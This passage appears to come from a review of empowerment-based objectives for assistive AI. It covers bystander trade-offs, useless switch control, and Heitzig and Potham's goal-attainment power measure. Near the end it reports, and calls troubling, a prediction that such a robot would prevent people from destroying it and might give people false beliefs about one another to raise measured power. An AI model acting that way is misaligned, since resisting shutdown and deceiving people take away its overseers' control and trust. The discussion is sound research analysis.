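One obvious way to protect the bystander is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 layouts. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The ordinary assistant disempowered the bystander far more often in these layouts than in the main experiment, so they were probably not typical. Even with better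 data, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

### Control that nobody wants

Another objection applies even when there is only one person to help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can connect a person's controls in one of two ways. In the first, the person can flip one of seven switches at each step or do nothing. This gives 8 options per step and 512 possible courses of events over three steps, or 9 bits, but the switches don't affect any of the person's four possible goals. In the second, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any of the four goals. This gives only 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's potential empowerment chooses the first way and leaves the person unable to reach any of their goals.

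An egoistic agent with this problem would waste its own time on a useless switch, as Belikov's example suggested, while an altruistic agent imposes the switch on someone else.

Using effective empowerment does not remove the difficulty. A person who goes straight to their goal has no random variation in their actions, so once the goal is fixed, the actions carry no information. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment might therefore get a higher score from an indecisive person than from a determined one. Measuring only control over things that matter to people would exclude the switches, but it requires the knowledge of people's goals that the method was supposed to do without.

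### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, set out a measure of human power that includes goals but does not require the robot to know which one a person has. For each goal $g$ that person $h$ might have, the robot estimates $C_h(g)$, the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

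$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$. Someone who can certainly reach either of two goals then has 1 bit of power, while someone with an even chance of reaching any one of four has 0 bits.

They depart from channel capacity partly because it has no clear interpretation in terms of achieving goals, and partly because it takes the best case over all ways of acting, whereas real people make mistakes. The estimate of $C_h(g)$ therefore uses a model of how people actually behave. Suppose a person is about seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, but one that maximised $I_h$ with $\zeta = 2$ would offer about six, because mistakes become more common with more options.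 For similar reasons, a robot might ask the person to confirm an order once if they give the wrong order one time in ten.

Channel capacity also provides no rule for combining several people's power. Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose a user and a bystander have 1 bit each, and an assistant could raise the user to 4 bits by reducing the bystander to 0. The sum of their power would rise from 2 to 4 bits, so an assistant that maximised the sum would do it. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ would fall from 0 to −0.09. No gain for the user, however large, could raise it above 0 again.

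Their measure depends heavily on the list of possible goals. If the list included every pattern of the seven switches, the useless switchboard would again look valuable. Heitzig and Potham think a system could derive suitable goals from general data about people, but they acknowledge that a poor choice of goals or an overly favourable model of human behaviour could mislead the robot. They prove their results for simplified situations and leave tests of the method to later work.

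Some of the behaviour they predict is also troubling. The robot would usually allow people to pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when they increased total human power as the formula measures it.

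An agent's power can also depend on someone else's cooperation. In the T-shaped corridor, A has 1.58 bits as long as B always steps aside, but B could stop doing so. Oberman, who studies AI systems that give advice, measures a person's power by what they can secure no matter what the system says. By that standard, A can count only on staying put or stepping back. Heitzig and Potham's measure takes the robot's policy as given, so it includes what people can do only with the robot's help. To discourage dependence, they suggest making the robot plan as if it might at any time start acting at random, or even start minimising human power.
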